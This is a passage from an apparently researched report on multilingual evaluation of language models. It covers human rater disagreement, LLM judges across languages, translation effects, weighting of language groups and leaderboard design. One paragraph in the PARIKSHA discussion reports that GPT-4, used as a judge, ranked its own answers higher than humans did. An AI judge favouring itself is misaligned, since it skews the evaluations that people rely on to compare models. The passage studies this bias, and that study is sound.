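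Other studies find little or no effect of demographics. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant effect of gender on how people labelled tweets once the analysis allowed for differences between the tweets. It reports an intraclass correlation of 92%, which it attributes to those differences. But this figure is little evidence about groups, because raters from two countries can still disagree about the same tweets. The relevant comparison is between the variation across groups and the variation across individuals, after removing the effect each tweet has on all raters.

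*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) analysed 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people. For the same comment, Black raters' scores averaged about 0.29 points higher than white raters' and 0.59 higher than Hispanic raters'. Scores also varied with age but barely differed between women and men. Each person gave about 50 ratings, and the standard errors are so small that the analysis appears to have treated these ratings as independent. Some of the smaller differences might disappear in an analysis that resampled raters.

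*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that adding raters' demographics to a model improved its predictions of their individual ratings by 10%, and adding both demographics and survey answers improved them by 22%. Most of the differences between individuals remained unexplained.

All of these studies concern labels such as "offensive" or "unsafe", not choices between chatbot answers, and most do not compare countries. They suggest that a person's country or demographic group is a poor guide to that person's judgments, but groups can still matter for a ranking. Suppose A wins 55% of comparisons in one country and 45% in another, with equal numbers of votes. Country then explains only 1% of the variance in individual votes, but the difference between the countries is 70 Elo points, almost three times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena. A 5-point difference explains 0.25% of the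 variance and is worth 35 Elo points. An evaluator deciding whether country matters for a ranking should therefore look at the difference in win rates and its uncertainty interval, not the share of variance explained.

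## Using language models as raters in many languages

A language model can judge far more answers than people can, which removes most of the sampling noise. *PARIKSHA*, the study of Indian languages, paid people 10 rupees (roughly 12 US cents) for each of about 90,000 judgments. At five minutes each, that is about 7,600 hours of work. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 can judge 1,000 items from a test set covering 47 language varieties for about $3. But the narrow confidence intervals from so many judgments don't show whether people in Kolkata or Lagos would agree with the model.

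### When a judge replaces people

*PARIKSHA* compared 30 models across ten languages, with 12 to 20 models in each. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts per language, half of them about local culture. Three native speakers judged each comparison, and the majority vote decided it. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons under similar instructions. Both the native speakers and GPT-4 also scored single answers. This is a crossed design, so any difference between the two rankings comes from the raters.

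| Language | Kendall's tau, pairwise | Pairs of models in opposite order | Kendall's tau, pointwise | Pairs of models in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 0.76 | 12% | 0.65 | 18% |
| Bengali | 0.66 | 17% | 0.43 | 29% |
| Gujarati | 0.85 | 8% | 0.75 | 13% |
| Marathi | 0.82 | 9% | 0.82 | 9% |
| Telugu | 0.70 | 15% | 0.91 | 5% |

The 15 models tested in Bengali make 105 pairs. GPT-4 and the human raters ranked about 18 of these pairs in opposite orders when they compared two answers at a time, and about 30 when they scored each answer separately. Across languages, GPT-4's rankings were closer to the human rankings on average when it compared answers, but Telugu is a clear exception.

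The advantage of pairwise judging fits a prediction in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which popularised the method. The paper predicted that absolute scores would probably shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes. Pointwise scores can also be too similar to rank models by. In an early trial for *MIRAGE-Bench* (2024), a test covering 18 languages, a pointwise judge gave 16 of 18 models about 4 out of 5.

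A tau of 0.76 is weak evidence of how well a judge would order today's leading models. The models in *PARIKSHA* ranged from Llama-2 7B, which was near the bottom in every language, to GPT-4o, and raters agree more easily on an order when the gaps are wide. In Marathi, GPT-4 often disagreed with people about individual comparisons but still produced a similar ranking. With ten models whose scores were nearly equal, the same rate of disagreement could produce a very different order.

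GPT-4 agreed less with people on the cultural prompts, but so did the people with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly, shows both effects:

| | Health and finance prompts | Cultural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, between people | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise, people and GPT-4 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Pointwise, between people | 0.49 | 0.47 |
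| Pointwise, people and GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

In the pairwise task, agreement with GPT-4 was 0.11 lower on the cultural prompts than on the others, but agreement between people was also 0.07 lower, so most of the drop may be because the cultural prompts were harder to agree on. In the pointwise task, people agreed almost as well on the cultural prompts as on the others, so those figures are better evidence that GPT-4 lacked local knowledge.

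GPT-4 declared fewer ties than people did. When the human raters had found hallucinations (invented facts) in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. This can change a ranking even if the judge agrees with people whenever they have a preference. Suppose people prefer A in 40 comparisons, prefer B in 30 and call the other 30 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate is 55%. If a judge agrees on the first 70 but gives 8 of the ties to A and 22 to B, A's win rate falls to 48% and B takes the lead.

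GPT-4 was also one of the models being ranked. Its average rank was 1.4 places better when GPT-4 was the judge than when humans were, the largest rise among 11 models tested in most of the languages. This is probably self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers. But GPT-4 also ranked Google's Gemini Pro higher than people did in the two languages where Gemini Pro was tested, so part of the effect may come from GPT-4 favouring a style that commercial models share.

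Self-preference is harder to avoid in languages that few models handle well, because the only models competent to judge may also be among those being ranked. Evaluators who face this problem should at least publish how each model ranks when the judge is a model from another company.

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* compared a human ranking of 21 models, based on 12,890 votes from its Basque voting site, with the models' scores on benchmarks that mostly have fixed answers. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the human ranking, while Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average. The voting site did not test an LLM judge.

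Even the Basque benchmarks, which reproduced most of the voters' ranking, put a different model first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every benchmark used to test both models, but voters put GPT-4o first by 35 points, and the two models' 90% intervals did not overlap. The arena calculated its points with base e, as Scale AI did, so this lead means that GPT-4o would beat Claude only about 52% of the time.

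In *Judging Instruction Responses in a Low-Resource Language*, Ponce, Gete and colleagues directly compare language model judges with people in Basque. They also question whether people are reliable enough at fine distinctions to serve as the standard. Judges can't be expected to match individual raters more closely than raters match one another.

### When one judge replaces another

Newer judges still disagree with people fairly often. Liu and colleagues tested three on MENLO, a set of human ratings of answers in 47 language varieties. When people had rated one of two answers higher, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B chose that answer 74.7% of the time and GPT-6.1 chose it 72.0% of the time. TypeSafe AI's Jev, which outputs probabilities for each verdict instead of text, did so 74.6% of the time at about a thirty-seventh of GPT-6.1's cost. The three have similar average accuracy, but even judges with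 the same accuracy can make different mistakes and so produce different rankings.

*LaoBench* (2025) compared how two judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, ranked models on their Lao answers. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.71, so the judges put about one pair of models in seven in opposite orders. On 50 randomly chosen prompts, the judges' choices matched those of Lao speakers 84% of the time. If each prompt supplied one comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 92%, which is too wide to show which judge's ranking Lao speakers would prefer.

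Rankings normally shift somewhat when the judge changes, even when the language stays the same. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models propose research hypotheses, replaced one Chinese company's judge with another's. Models moved by 1.17 places on average, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.92. An evaluator needs a baseline like this before attributing a judge's unusual Lao or Hindi ranking to language or culture.

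### When the language changes

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tests whether language alone affects a judge's verdict. It uses 419 English instructions, each with two answers, one of which follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini translated the instructions and answers into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and was told to keep any mistakes. Four judges compared each pair of answers in every version, in both orders. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts on the translated pairs differed from the same judge's verdict on the English originals.

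Language may not be responsible for all of these changes. Swapping the order of the answers changed 12.1% of English verdicts on average, almost as many as the 12.7% that changed between English and Chinese. Yin did not test how many verdicts would change if the English text were reworded. The translations may also have altered some answers, although between 9.1% and 13.8% of verdicts still changed after Yin excluded 19 suspicious items.

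The drop in accuracy is better evidence that language affects the judges. All four judges picked the better answer 3 to 6 percentage points less often in Chinese than in English. They also became more sensitive to the order of the answers. In the mixed-language version, swapping the order changed 18.1% of verdicts.

Yin found no general preference for English. When the judges compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they rated the two as tied in 82% to 98% of cases. When they chose one, it was more often the Chinese version.

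Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, reached a different result with other judges and a different task. They gave seven judges exam questions in 15 languages, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages, then Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than chance. The gap was wider in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering.

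When judges compared an English answer with one in another language, most favoured the English answer if the question was also in English. Judges differed when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, which was trained specifically for multilingual judging, usually favoured the other language.

These findings can both be true. A judge that calls two equally good answers a tie may still lean towards English when it can't tell which of two different answers is right. This preference affects a ranking when a model answers some non-English prompts in English, as weaker models sometimes do. Suppose a model answers one in eight Swahili prompts in English, and Swahili speakers would choose those answers in 20% of comparisons, while the judge chooses them in 70%. That difference adds about 6 percentage points to the model's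 overall win rate on Swahili prompts.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the language of the answers affects judges more than the language of the question. The mixed-language test supports this. For the same-language test, the printed formulas swap the two effects, so that part of the conclusion is less certain.

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges gave consistent verdicts across 23 languages by asking them whether proposed answers to exam questions were correct. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, Jev 93.4% and Qwen 85.7%. Jev matched its English verdicts 96.8% of the time in Albanian but only 77.5% in Yoruba. In languages with little training text, most of Jev's changed verdicts were new errors, usually because it accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English. Accepting wrong answers helps the weakest models most, because those models give more of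 them.

A judge can be consistent across languages without matching people's preferences, for example by applying American tastes in every language. GPT-6.1 was the most consistent of the three judges on exam questions, but it agreed least with human ratings on MENLO.

Evaluators can also write the judge's instructions in the language of the answers. This made almost no difference for Jev, whose accuracy on MENLO comparisons in eight languages was 67.4% with English instructions and 67.0% with translated ones.

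The choice of prompt affects other judges more. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores for African-language translations with human scores. When the prompt was in the target language, the correlation was 0.46 for Google's Gemma and 0.22 for Aya. When the prompt gave the judge a role to play, it was 0.42 for Gemma and 0.40 for Aya. An evaluator who used target-language prompts might conclude that Aya could barely judge these translations, even though the role prompt nearly doubled its correlation with human scores. English instructions are a reasonable default, but the choice needs testing for each judge.

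### What flipped verdicts do to a win rate

A flip rate of 12% can be harmless or can reverse a ranking, depending on which model gains. Suppose A truly beats B in 55% of comparisons. If each verdict has a 12% chance of flipping, whoever won it, A's recorded win rate is

$$0.55 \times 0.88 + 0.45 \times 0.12 = 0.538$$

or about 54%. A loses 6.6 wins in every 100 comparisons and gains 5.4. If instead all the flips turn wins for A into wins for B, A's win rate falls to 43%, and the order reverses. Both cases have the same flip rate:

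| Wins A loses per 100 comparisons | Wins A gains | A's recorded win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55% | +35 |
| 6.6 | 5.4 | 54% | +26 |
| 8.5 | 3.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 43% | −49 |

Random flips in verdicts pull every win rate towards 50% but preserve the true order of the models, so an evaluator can compensate with more prompts. At a flip rate of 12%, each lead shrinks by 24%, and detecting it takes about 1.7 times as many verdicts. When the flips favour one model, more prompts only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong order.

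Yin's data look more like the random case. Switching from English to Chinese changed about 10 in every 100 of GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts from right to wrong and about 4 from wrong to right. Flipping 14% of its English verdicts at random would have changed about 11 from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. But Yin's test did not compare named models, so it could not detect a bias towards one developer's Chinese. To check for one, an evaluator has to count the flips separately for each model being ranked.

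### Judges from different countries, and judges with a persona

If a language model absorbs its developers' culture, a judge built in China might rank models as Chinese raters do, and one built in the United States might rank them as American raters do. Evaluators could also tell a single judge to answer as a person from each country in turn. Very little evidence shows that either approach works. None of the studies below compares a ranking of models by such judges with a ranking by the people the judges are supposed to represent.

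Gemini, an American model, and Qwen, a Chinese one, produced different rankings when they judged Lao answers. Nationality may not be the reason, since the two models differ in many other ways. To attribute the difference to nationality, an evaluator would need to test several judges from each country and find that rankings differ more between the countries than within them.

In two studies, judges from the two countries agreed with people about equally often. *The Culture Within* (2026) used Gemma and Qwen to decide whether answers respected a country's documented norms. Human annotators agreed with Gemma on 85.7% of 105 annotations and with Qwen on 86.7%, a difference of one annotation. But both judges were given the norm in writing, so they needed little cultural knowledge.

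*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had five judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen, score AI-generated stories for five African communities. Their scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 with those of Luo raters, but only at 0.26 to 0.40 with those of Xhosa raters. The correlation depended far more on the community than on where the judge came from. Luo and Xhosa raters agreed among themselves to about the same degree, so disagreement among raters does not explain the difference.

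Personas change models' answers to questionnaires. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models with American and Chinese participants in two surveys of values and morals, and found that the models' answers were closer to the Americans'. The gap was smaller when the prompt was in Chinese, when the model was told it was from China, and when a Chinese company had made it. In one of the surveys, a persona worked better when it matched the model's country of origin, so telling an American-made judge to act Chinese may be less effective than telling a Chinese-made one.

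These results do not carry over to rankings of language models. Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that values surveys are a poor guide to what people prefer from a chatbot. *Jury Duty* (2026) comes closer to testing how models judge. It prompts models that can read images to answer as a typical American or a typical Chinese person, in both English and Chinese, and also collects human annotations. But the models rate items such as images of food, not competing language models.

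Even if a language model playing a persona always predicted the majority view, it could rank models incorrectly. Suppose that on 40% of prompts, 70% of a country's raters prefer model A's answer to model B's, and on the other 60%, 45% do. A's win rate among people is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45%, or 55%. A judge that votes with the majority gives A a win rate of only 40%, which reverses the ranking. A persona such as "a typical Brazilian" gives one preference for each pair of answers, so it hides disagreement among Brazilians. A judge that accurately estimated the share of people who prefer A's answer could avoid this problem.

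### What a panel of judges corrects

Many multilingual evaluations rely on a single LLM judge or on several from the same model family. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual evaluations. Fifteen used judges from only one model family, and in ten of those the family was GPT.

A panel of judges reduces errors that its members make independently. If three judges each match people's choices 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority matches those choices 84% of the time. A model that truly wins 60% of comparisons would have a recorded win rate of about 55% with one judge and 57% with the panel.

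The gain disappears if the judges make the same mistakes. Judges trained on similar text may misread the same Yoruba idiom or favour the same polished style, and the panel's verdict will then be as wrong as any member's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states in its subtitle that consensus among LLMs is not human alignment. The paper covers 42 judges and includes tests in Indian languages.

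Liu and colleagues found that combining judges can help very little. They sent the roughly 10% of cases where Jev was least confident to a second judge. With GPT-6.1 as the second judge, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 92.7% on exam questions but stayed at 74.6% on MENLO comparisons, where using Qwen instead raised it only to 75.0%.

Weighting judges by reliability doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability from the verdicts alone and gives reliable judges more weight. This can reduce the influence of a judge that votes almost at random. But if most of the panel misjudges Yoruba text in the same way, the one judge that judges it accurately will appear unreliable.

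Using a panel of judges reduces self-preference but does not remove it. If one of five judges raises its own win rate by 10 percentage points, the panel's average rises by 2. If all five judges are also being ranked and have the same bias, each gets this bonus, but a model from a small Basque or Indian developer with no judge on the panel does not. Excluding each judge from comparisons that involve its own model family removes the bonus, but different panels then judge different pairs of models. That can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking in the same way as an uneven mix of human voters. Using judges from families that are not being ranked avoids both problems.

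### Checking a judge against local raters

Of the 33 papers in the survey, 23 checked their judge against human judgments or known correct answers in at least one language, and eight made no such check. Some of the 23 checked only the easiest language. One paper built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

An evaluator should check every language in which the judge will produce a ranking:

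1. Fix the judge's exact version and prompt, and have it judge every pair of answers in both orders. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software library for running such evaluations, makes it easy to swap judges and supports 33 languages chosen after tests of its judges. Its developers plan to keep updating the default judge, so results from different months may not be comparable unless the version is recorded.
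2. Screen out unstable judges before paying anyone. Translate a few hundred comparisons whose correct verdict is known, have bilingual readers check a sample of the translations, and count the flips. Add pairs made of an answer and its own translation, which should end in ties.
3. Draw a random sample of the real comparisons, including prompts about local matters and pairs of models with close scores. Have at least three residents judge each one without seeing the judge's verdict.
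4. Test whether the judge agrees with local raters as well as they agree with each other.
5. Fit one ranking to the people's votes and another to the judge's verdicts on the same comparisons. List each model's shift in Elo points with an interval, and look for models that the judge favours, especially its own relatives.
6. Use the judge's ranking only in languages where it passes. In the others, rank the models by human votes or publish no ranking.

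For the fourth step, *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, used a procedure called the alt-test. It leaves out one human rater at a time and compares how well the judge and the missing rater agree with the remaining people, with a small allowance in the judge's favour because it is cheaper. The judge passes if it does at least as well as half of the human raters. A pass shows that the judge is about as good as one more local rater, but it may still be biased towards one model, so the fifth step is still necessary.

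*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) tests language-model judges against human votes from Arena in 13 languages, but about 58% of the prompts are in English. A single error margin for all the languages would mostly describe English and would hide failures in languages with few prompts.

The sample has to be larger than most evaluators might expect. If the judge and people disagree on a quarter of comparisons, an evaluator needs 400 comparisons rated by both to measure the difference between a model's win rate from the judge and its win rate from people to within about 5 percentage points. For 20 models, that takes 4,000 comparisons in each language, since every comparison involves two models. Five percentage points equals about 35 Elo points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena, so a check of this size can catch a serious bias but cannot show that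 the judge has the top ten in the right order.

The same human votes can also correct the judge. Let h be a model's win rate among people on the shared sample, j its win rate under the judge on that sample, and J its win rate under the judge on all prompts:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = h + \lambda\,(J - j)$$

When win rates are near 50%, the best weight λ for the judge's ratings is about 2a − 1, where a is the share of comparisons on which the judge agrees with a person. Suppose the judge gives A a win rate of 58% on 5,000 prompts. On the 400 prompts that people also judged, A's win rate is 60% according to the judge and 51% according to people. If a = 0.75, λ is 0.5 and the corrected win rate is 51 + 0.5 × (58 − 60), or 50%, so A is level with its rivals.

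This correction also shows how much precision the judge's verdicts can add. If the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, roughly as the judges on MENLO did, even an unlimited number of its verdicts adds only as much precision as a third more human votes. At 90% agreement, it is equivalent to having nearly three times as many human votes.

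## Combining groups, and claiming that a model is better across languages

An evaluator who has a reliable win rate for each language still has to decide how much weight to give each language before saying which model is better overall. In an invented example, model A beats model B in 58% of English comparisons, 52% of Spanish, 45% of Hindi and 42% of Swahili. English supplies 65% of the votes, Spanish 20%, Hindi 10% and Swahili 5%. A wins 54.7% of the pooled votes, but its average win rate is 49.25% if each language counts equally. From the same votes, A's developer could correctly report that people across the four languages prefer A, and B's developer could correctly report the opposite.

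### Five ways to combine the same votes

An overall win rate W is a weighted average of the groups' win rates:

$$W = \sum_g w_g\,p_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

Here p_g is A's win rate in group g, and w_g is the group's weight. Evaluators usually choose one of three sets of weights:

$$w_g = \frac{n_g}{\sum_h n_h}\ \text{(votes as they come)} \qquad w_g = \frac{1}{G}\ \text{(equal)} \qquad w_g = \frac{N_g}{\sum_h N_h}\ \text{(target population)}$$

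Here n_g is the number of votes from group g, G is the number of groups, and N_g is the size of group g in a target population, such as the adults of several countries or the users of a product. Statisticians call the third choice, weighting by N_g, post-stratification. An evaluator can also avoid averages by requiring a model to win in every group or by publishing a separate ranking for each group.

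| Rule | Weights for English, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili | A's win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as they come | 65, 20, 10, 5 | 54.7% | A |
| Equal weights | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 49.25% | B |
| Users of an invented app in India | 20, 10, 60, 10 | 48.0% | B |
| Win in every language | none | none | Neither |
| Separate rankings | none | 58%, 52%, 45%, 42% | A in English and Spanish, B in Hindi and Swahili |

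Pooling votes without weighting them favours whoever votes most. It also gives developers a reason to focus on the language with the most votes. Raising A's English win rate by one percentage point adds 0.65 points to its pooled result, while the same improvement in Swahili adds 0.05.

Equal weights favour speakers of small languages, and the result depends on what counts as a group. If the evaluator splits English into British and American English, and A wins 58% in both, A's average rises from 49.25% to 51% and A takes the lead, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The evaluator should therefore choose the groups before seeing any results.

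Weighting by population gives more influence to large language communities, including people who may never use a chatbot. Weighting by current users suits a company choosing a model for its own product, but it can hide poor performance in some languages. If the product writes poor Swahili, few Swahili speakers will keep using it, so their low opinion will carry little weight.

Post-stratification multiplies each vote by its group's target share divided by its share of the votes. For the app in India, each Hindi vote counts 6 times and each English vote 0.31 times. The evaluator can do the same for age or education within a language. This corrects the mix of groups but not the choice of people within them. If all the Swahili votes came from students in Nairobi, doubling their weight would give those students more influence without adding the views of other Swahili speakers.

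Requiring a win in every language favours models with no weak language and lets any one group block the claim that a model is better. It also needs a lot of data. Suppose model A's true win rate is 55% in each of 20 languages, and the evaluator collects 1,570 votes in each. The chance that all 20 confidence intervals lie above 50% is only about 65%. A more practical rule is that A must win on average and must not trail by more than, say, 3 percentage points in any language.

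Separate rankings are most useful to people who know which group they belong to, and to companies that can run more than one model. In the invented example, a company could use A for English and Spanish and B for Hindi and Swahili. With the original vote shares, people would then prefer the model they were given in 56.5% of comparisons, compared with 54.7% if everyone were given A. Some organisations build a separate voting site. Khan (2025), in *Indic LLM-Arena*, introduces one for India from the research group AI4Bharat, arguing that existing leaderboards overwhelmingly centre on English and test models on Western contexts.

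### Weights, precision and scores

Suppose the four win rates come from 2,000 votes: 1,300 in English, 400 in Spanish, 200 in Hindi and 100 in Swahili. The pooled result is 54.7%, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The equal-weight result is 49.25%, with a wider margin of 3.3 points because the 100 Swahili votes determine a quarter of it. For the app in India, the margin is 4.3 points. Only the pooled result differs clearly from a tie, so the lead B's developer would announce could easily be due to chance. It would take about 16,800 votes, divided equally among the four languages, for the interval around 49.25% to lie wholly below 50%.

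An evaluator can avoid most of this loss by choosing the weights first and collecting votes in the same proportions. If 1,200 of the 2,000 votes were in Hindi and 400 in English, to match the app's users, the margin of error for the app would fall from 4.3 points to 2.2.

With more than two models, the evaluator can weight the votes inside a single Bradley–Terry fit or average the scores from separate fits. Averaging scores gives more influence to groups with strong preferences. Suppose model A beats model B in 95% of comparisons in one group and 25% in each of two others. If the groups' votes are weighted equally, A's average win rate is 48%, so B leads. If their Elo scores are averaged instead, A leads by 43 points, because it is 512 points ahead in the first group and 191 behind in each of the others. When win rates are close to even, the two methods nearly agree. In the four-language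 case, both put A about 5 points behind with equal weights.

An evaluator who wants each group to have equal influence should weight the votes so that the groups count equally within every pair of models as well as overall, to rule out Simpson's paradox.

### Same pairwise results, different voters

All of these rules rely on group labels, but people with the same label may disagree. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise results alone cannot reveal such a split. Its hypothetical example has six models, a to f, and two populations of voters.

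In the first population, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second population consists of ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. Half of its people put a first, 30% put b first and 20% put c first, and everyone puts f fourth. In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of comparisons in each of the 15 pairs. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore produces the same ranking for both, with a first and f last.

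If each person tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best, everyone in the second population finds their favourite. In the first, 40% of people are choosing among the three models they like least. Replacing c with f in the top three would give everyone in the first population their favourite too.

Haghtalab and colleagues look for rankings that prevent this. They adapt a condition called local stability from the theory of committee elections. For every k, and for every model a outside the top k,

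$$\Pr(\text{a user prefers } a \text{ to all of the top } k) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

With k = 3, a ranking fails if more than a third of users prefer the same excluded model to all three models at the top. The ranking here fails in the first population, where 40% prefer f to a, b and c, but passes in the second, where nobody prefers an excluded model to all three.

Their method builds a top-k list in rounds. Each round chooses a small set of models that represents the people whom earlier rounds left unsatisfied, and the sets get smaller as fewer people remain. To produce a ranking, the method builds lists of increasing size, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 models, and places the models new to each list below those from smaller lists.

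Haghtalab and colleagues prove a much weaker condition than the one they aim for. For a single list, the proven limit is slightly above 16/k, while the target is 1/k. Turning lists into a ranking multiplies the proven limit by four, to about 64/k. A limit above 100% rules nothing out, so the proof guarantees nothing about the top ten, or even the top 60, of a leaderboard.

The method did far better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models in Arena's public votes and simulated voters whose rankings cluster around those of the 20 largest prompt categories. When voters within a cluster nearly agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the 1/k condition for the top four and top five. With moderate disagreement it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of disagreement it never failed. The new rankings met the condition every time. The clusters are based on topics such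 as coding, and the simulation assumes they exist, so it shows that the current method can fail, but not how many real voters that method leaves out or whether those voters share a language or country.

Applying the method to real people would require collecting data differently, because it needs many comparisons from each person and chooses each pair based on earlier answers. Most public votes come from people who compare only a few models, and Arena's votes are anonymous. A separate Hindi ranking would expose the problem if the 40% in the first population all wrote in Hindi, but if they were spread evenly over all languages, only votes linked by person would. Evaluators who recruit their own raters should give each an anonymous identifier and have them compare several of the leading models.

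### Publishing a handful of rankings

Moondra and colleagues propose a "portfolio", a small set of rankings, as a compromise between one ranking and hundreds. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings gives the winning model a high enough probability of winning. They start with 389 candidates: the global ranking and rankings fitted to votes from single languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these. To choose among them, they use a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the ranking that covers the most remaining votes, and an optimisation method that looks for the smallest possible set. Five rankings cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking alone.

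That result looks like evidence of five types of voter, but random rankings with extreme scores would do about as well. The chosen rankings also suggest overfitting, meaning that they match chance patterns in the votes. To cover 95% of votes with a winning probability of at least 65%, the greedy search picked these five:

- Thai, all topics
- Dutch, creativity
- Japanese, mathematics
- Arabic, code
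- Romanian, domain knowledge

English is the most common language in the data, yet none of the five rankings comes from English votes. Thai voters and Dutch creative writers are unlikely to describe English speakers' preferences better than English speakers do. Rankings from small groups simply have more extreme scores, so they give a high probability to whichever model they favour.

Making the test stricter barely increases the number of rankings needed. Covering 95% of votes takes six rankings when the winner must have a 90% probability, and seven when it must have 95%. Human choices between good models are much less predictable than either probability implies. Six or seven random rankings with extreme scores would cover 98% or 99% of votes.

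Coverage also counts a vote if any ranking in the portfolio fits it, although nobody knows in advance which one will. For a fair test, an evaluator should choose the portfolio using one set of votes and measure coverage on another. The evaluator should assign a ranking to each new vote beforehand, based on something already known, such as the vote's language. Random rankings would then predict only about half the votes, so a higher share would be evidence that the portfolio works.

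Moondra and colleagues also select portfolios of language models, which a company could offer as a short menu. They report that a portfolio of six models satisfies 39% of voters, against 21% for the top six of the global ranking. These figures are not quite comparable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes first on both lists, satisfies 16.2% of voters by itself on one list and 10.6% on the other. The estimates also depend on inferring what each voter thinks of models they never saw, using rankings that may be overfitted. A company could test its menu directly by offering it to new users and recording how many prefer one of the models on it to the overall leader.

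### Letting users set the weights

If no single set of weights suits everyone, each user could choose their own. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface for Arena's public votes that lets users weight different types of prompts. They sorted the prompts into 8 broad topics, 53 narrower categories and 400 small clusters. A user selects topics from a tree, reads sample prompts, and sets how much each topic counts. The model ranking updates immediately and shows each model's win rate in every selected category.

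The choice of topics can change the ranking substantially. About 30% of the prompts concern programming and software, so a school or hospital that relies on the overall ranking is largely using software developers' priorities. The ranking for data processing and analysis correlates with the overall ranking at only 0.60, although noise in the rankings of small categories lowers the correlation somewhat. Three of the eight Claude models are in the top five for that category, but none is in the overall top 20.

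Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models used the interface while Jung and colleagues interviewed them. The interviews suggest that practitioners find the interface useful for exploring results, but the study did not test whether it helps them choose better models.

The weights apply to prompts, not raters, so a user in Jakarta can give cooking questions more weight, but the votes on those questions still come from whoever asked them. A version for multilingual evaluation would need a second set of weights for countries or languages, and enough votes for every combination of these with a prompt category. Four languages and 53 categories make 212 combinations, so 2,000 votes would average fewer than ten per combination, and evaluators would need partial pooling to stabilize the estimates.

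An adjustable ranking also makes it easier to pick a convenient result. In the four-language case, A's developer can get one just by giving English more weight. Anyone quoting a customised ranking should publish its settings and the default ranking.

### One ranking or many

A single ranking is easy to use, which matters because many buyers can afford to install and test only one model. It is also more precise. In the four-language case, the pooled win rate has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with nearly 10 for Swahili alone. And when an evaluator fixes one set of weights in advance, developers have fewer results to choose from. If models A and B are equally good in 20 languages, A still has a 40% chance of a statistically significant lead in at least one of them.

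The case against a single ranking is that the weight given to each group affects whose problems are visible in the result. *HealMed* (2026) tested medical answers in nine languages, using an LLM judge to score ten models. In English, 10.3% of answers scored below 3. The figure was 17.4% across German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese, 22.8% in Thai, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. An equal average over the nine languages is about 25%, close to the Thai figure. A hospital in Durban that relied on that average would expect about a quarter of answers to be poor, but in Zulu more than half would be.

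Pairwise win rates would hide even more, because one model can beat another in Zulu when both write poor answers. The *HealMed* scores come from a judge, which could explain some of the gap, but the problems in Swahili and Zulu were mainly with language quality.

The best default is for evaluators to publish a single ranking, with weights fixed in advance, beside the results for every group. If the groups agree on the leader, the single ranking is a fair summary. If they clearly disagree, the evaluator should say so in the headline, because a reader who sees only "A is better" will choose the wrong model for some of the groups.

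### What developers have claimed

Recent announcements rarely contain enough information to apply any of this. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* (March 2026) reported that the larger of the Indian company's two models "wins on average 90%" in a test of Indian languages. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* gives human win rates in five languages for Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) claims "best-in-class performance on multilingual conversations" for a later model, Mistral Large 3.

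| Model | Who or what judged | Languages | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Google's Gemini 3 | 22 Indian languages, each in two scripts | An average, with no weights given |
| Mistral Medium 3 | People working for a third party, with no details of their backgrounds | English, French, Spanish, German, Arabic | None, since each language has its own result |
| Mistral Large 3 | Not named in the announcement's text | Languages other than English and Chinese, with no list | Not given |

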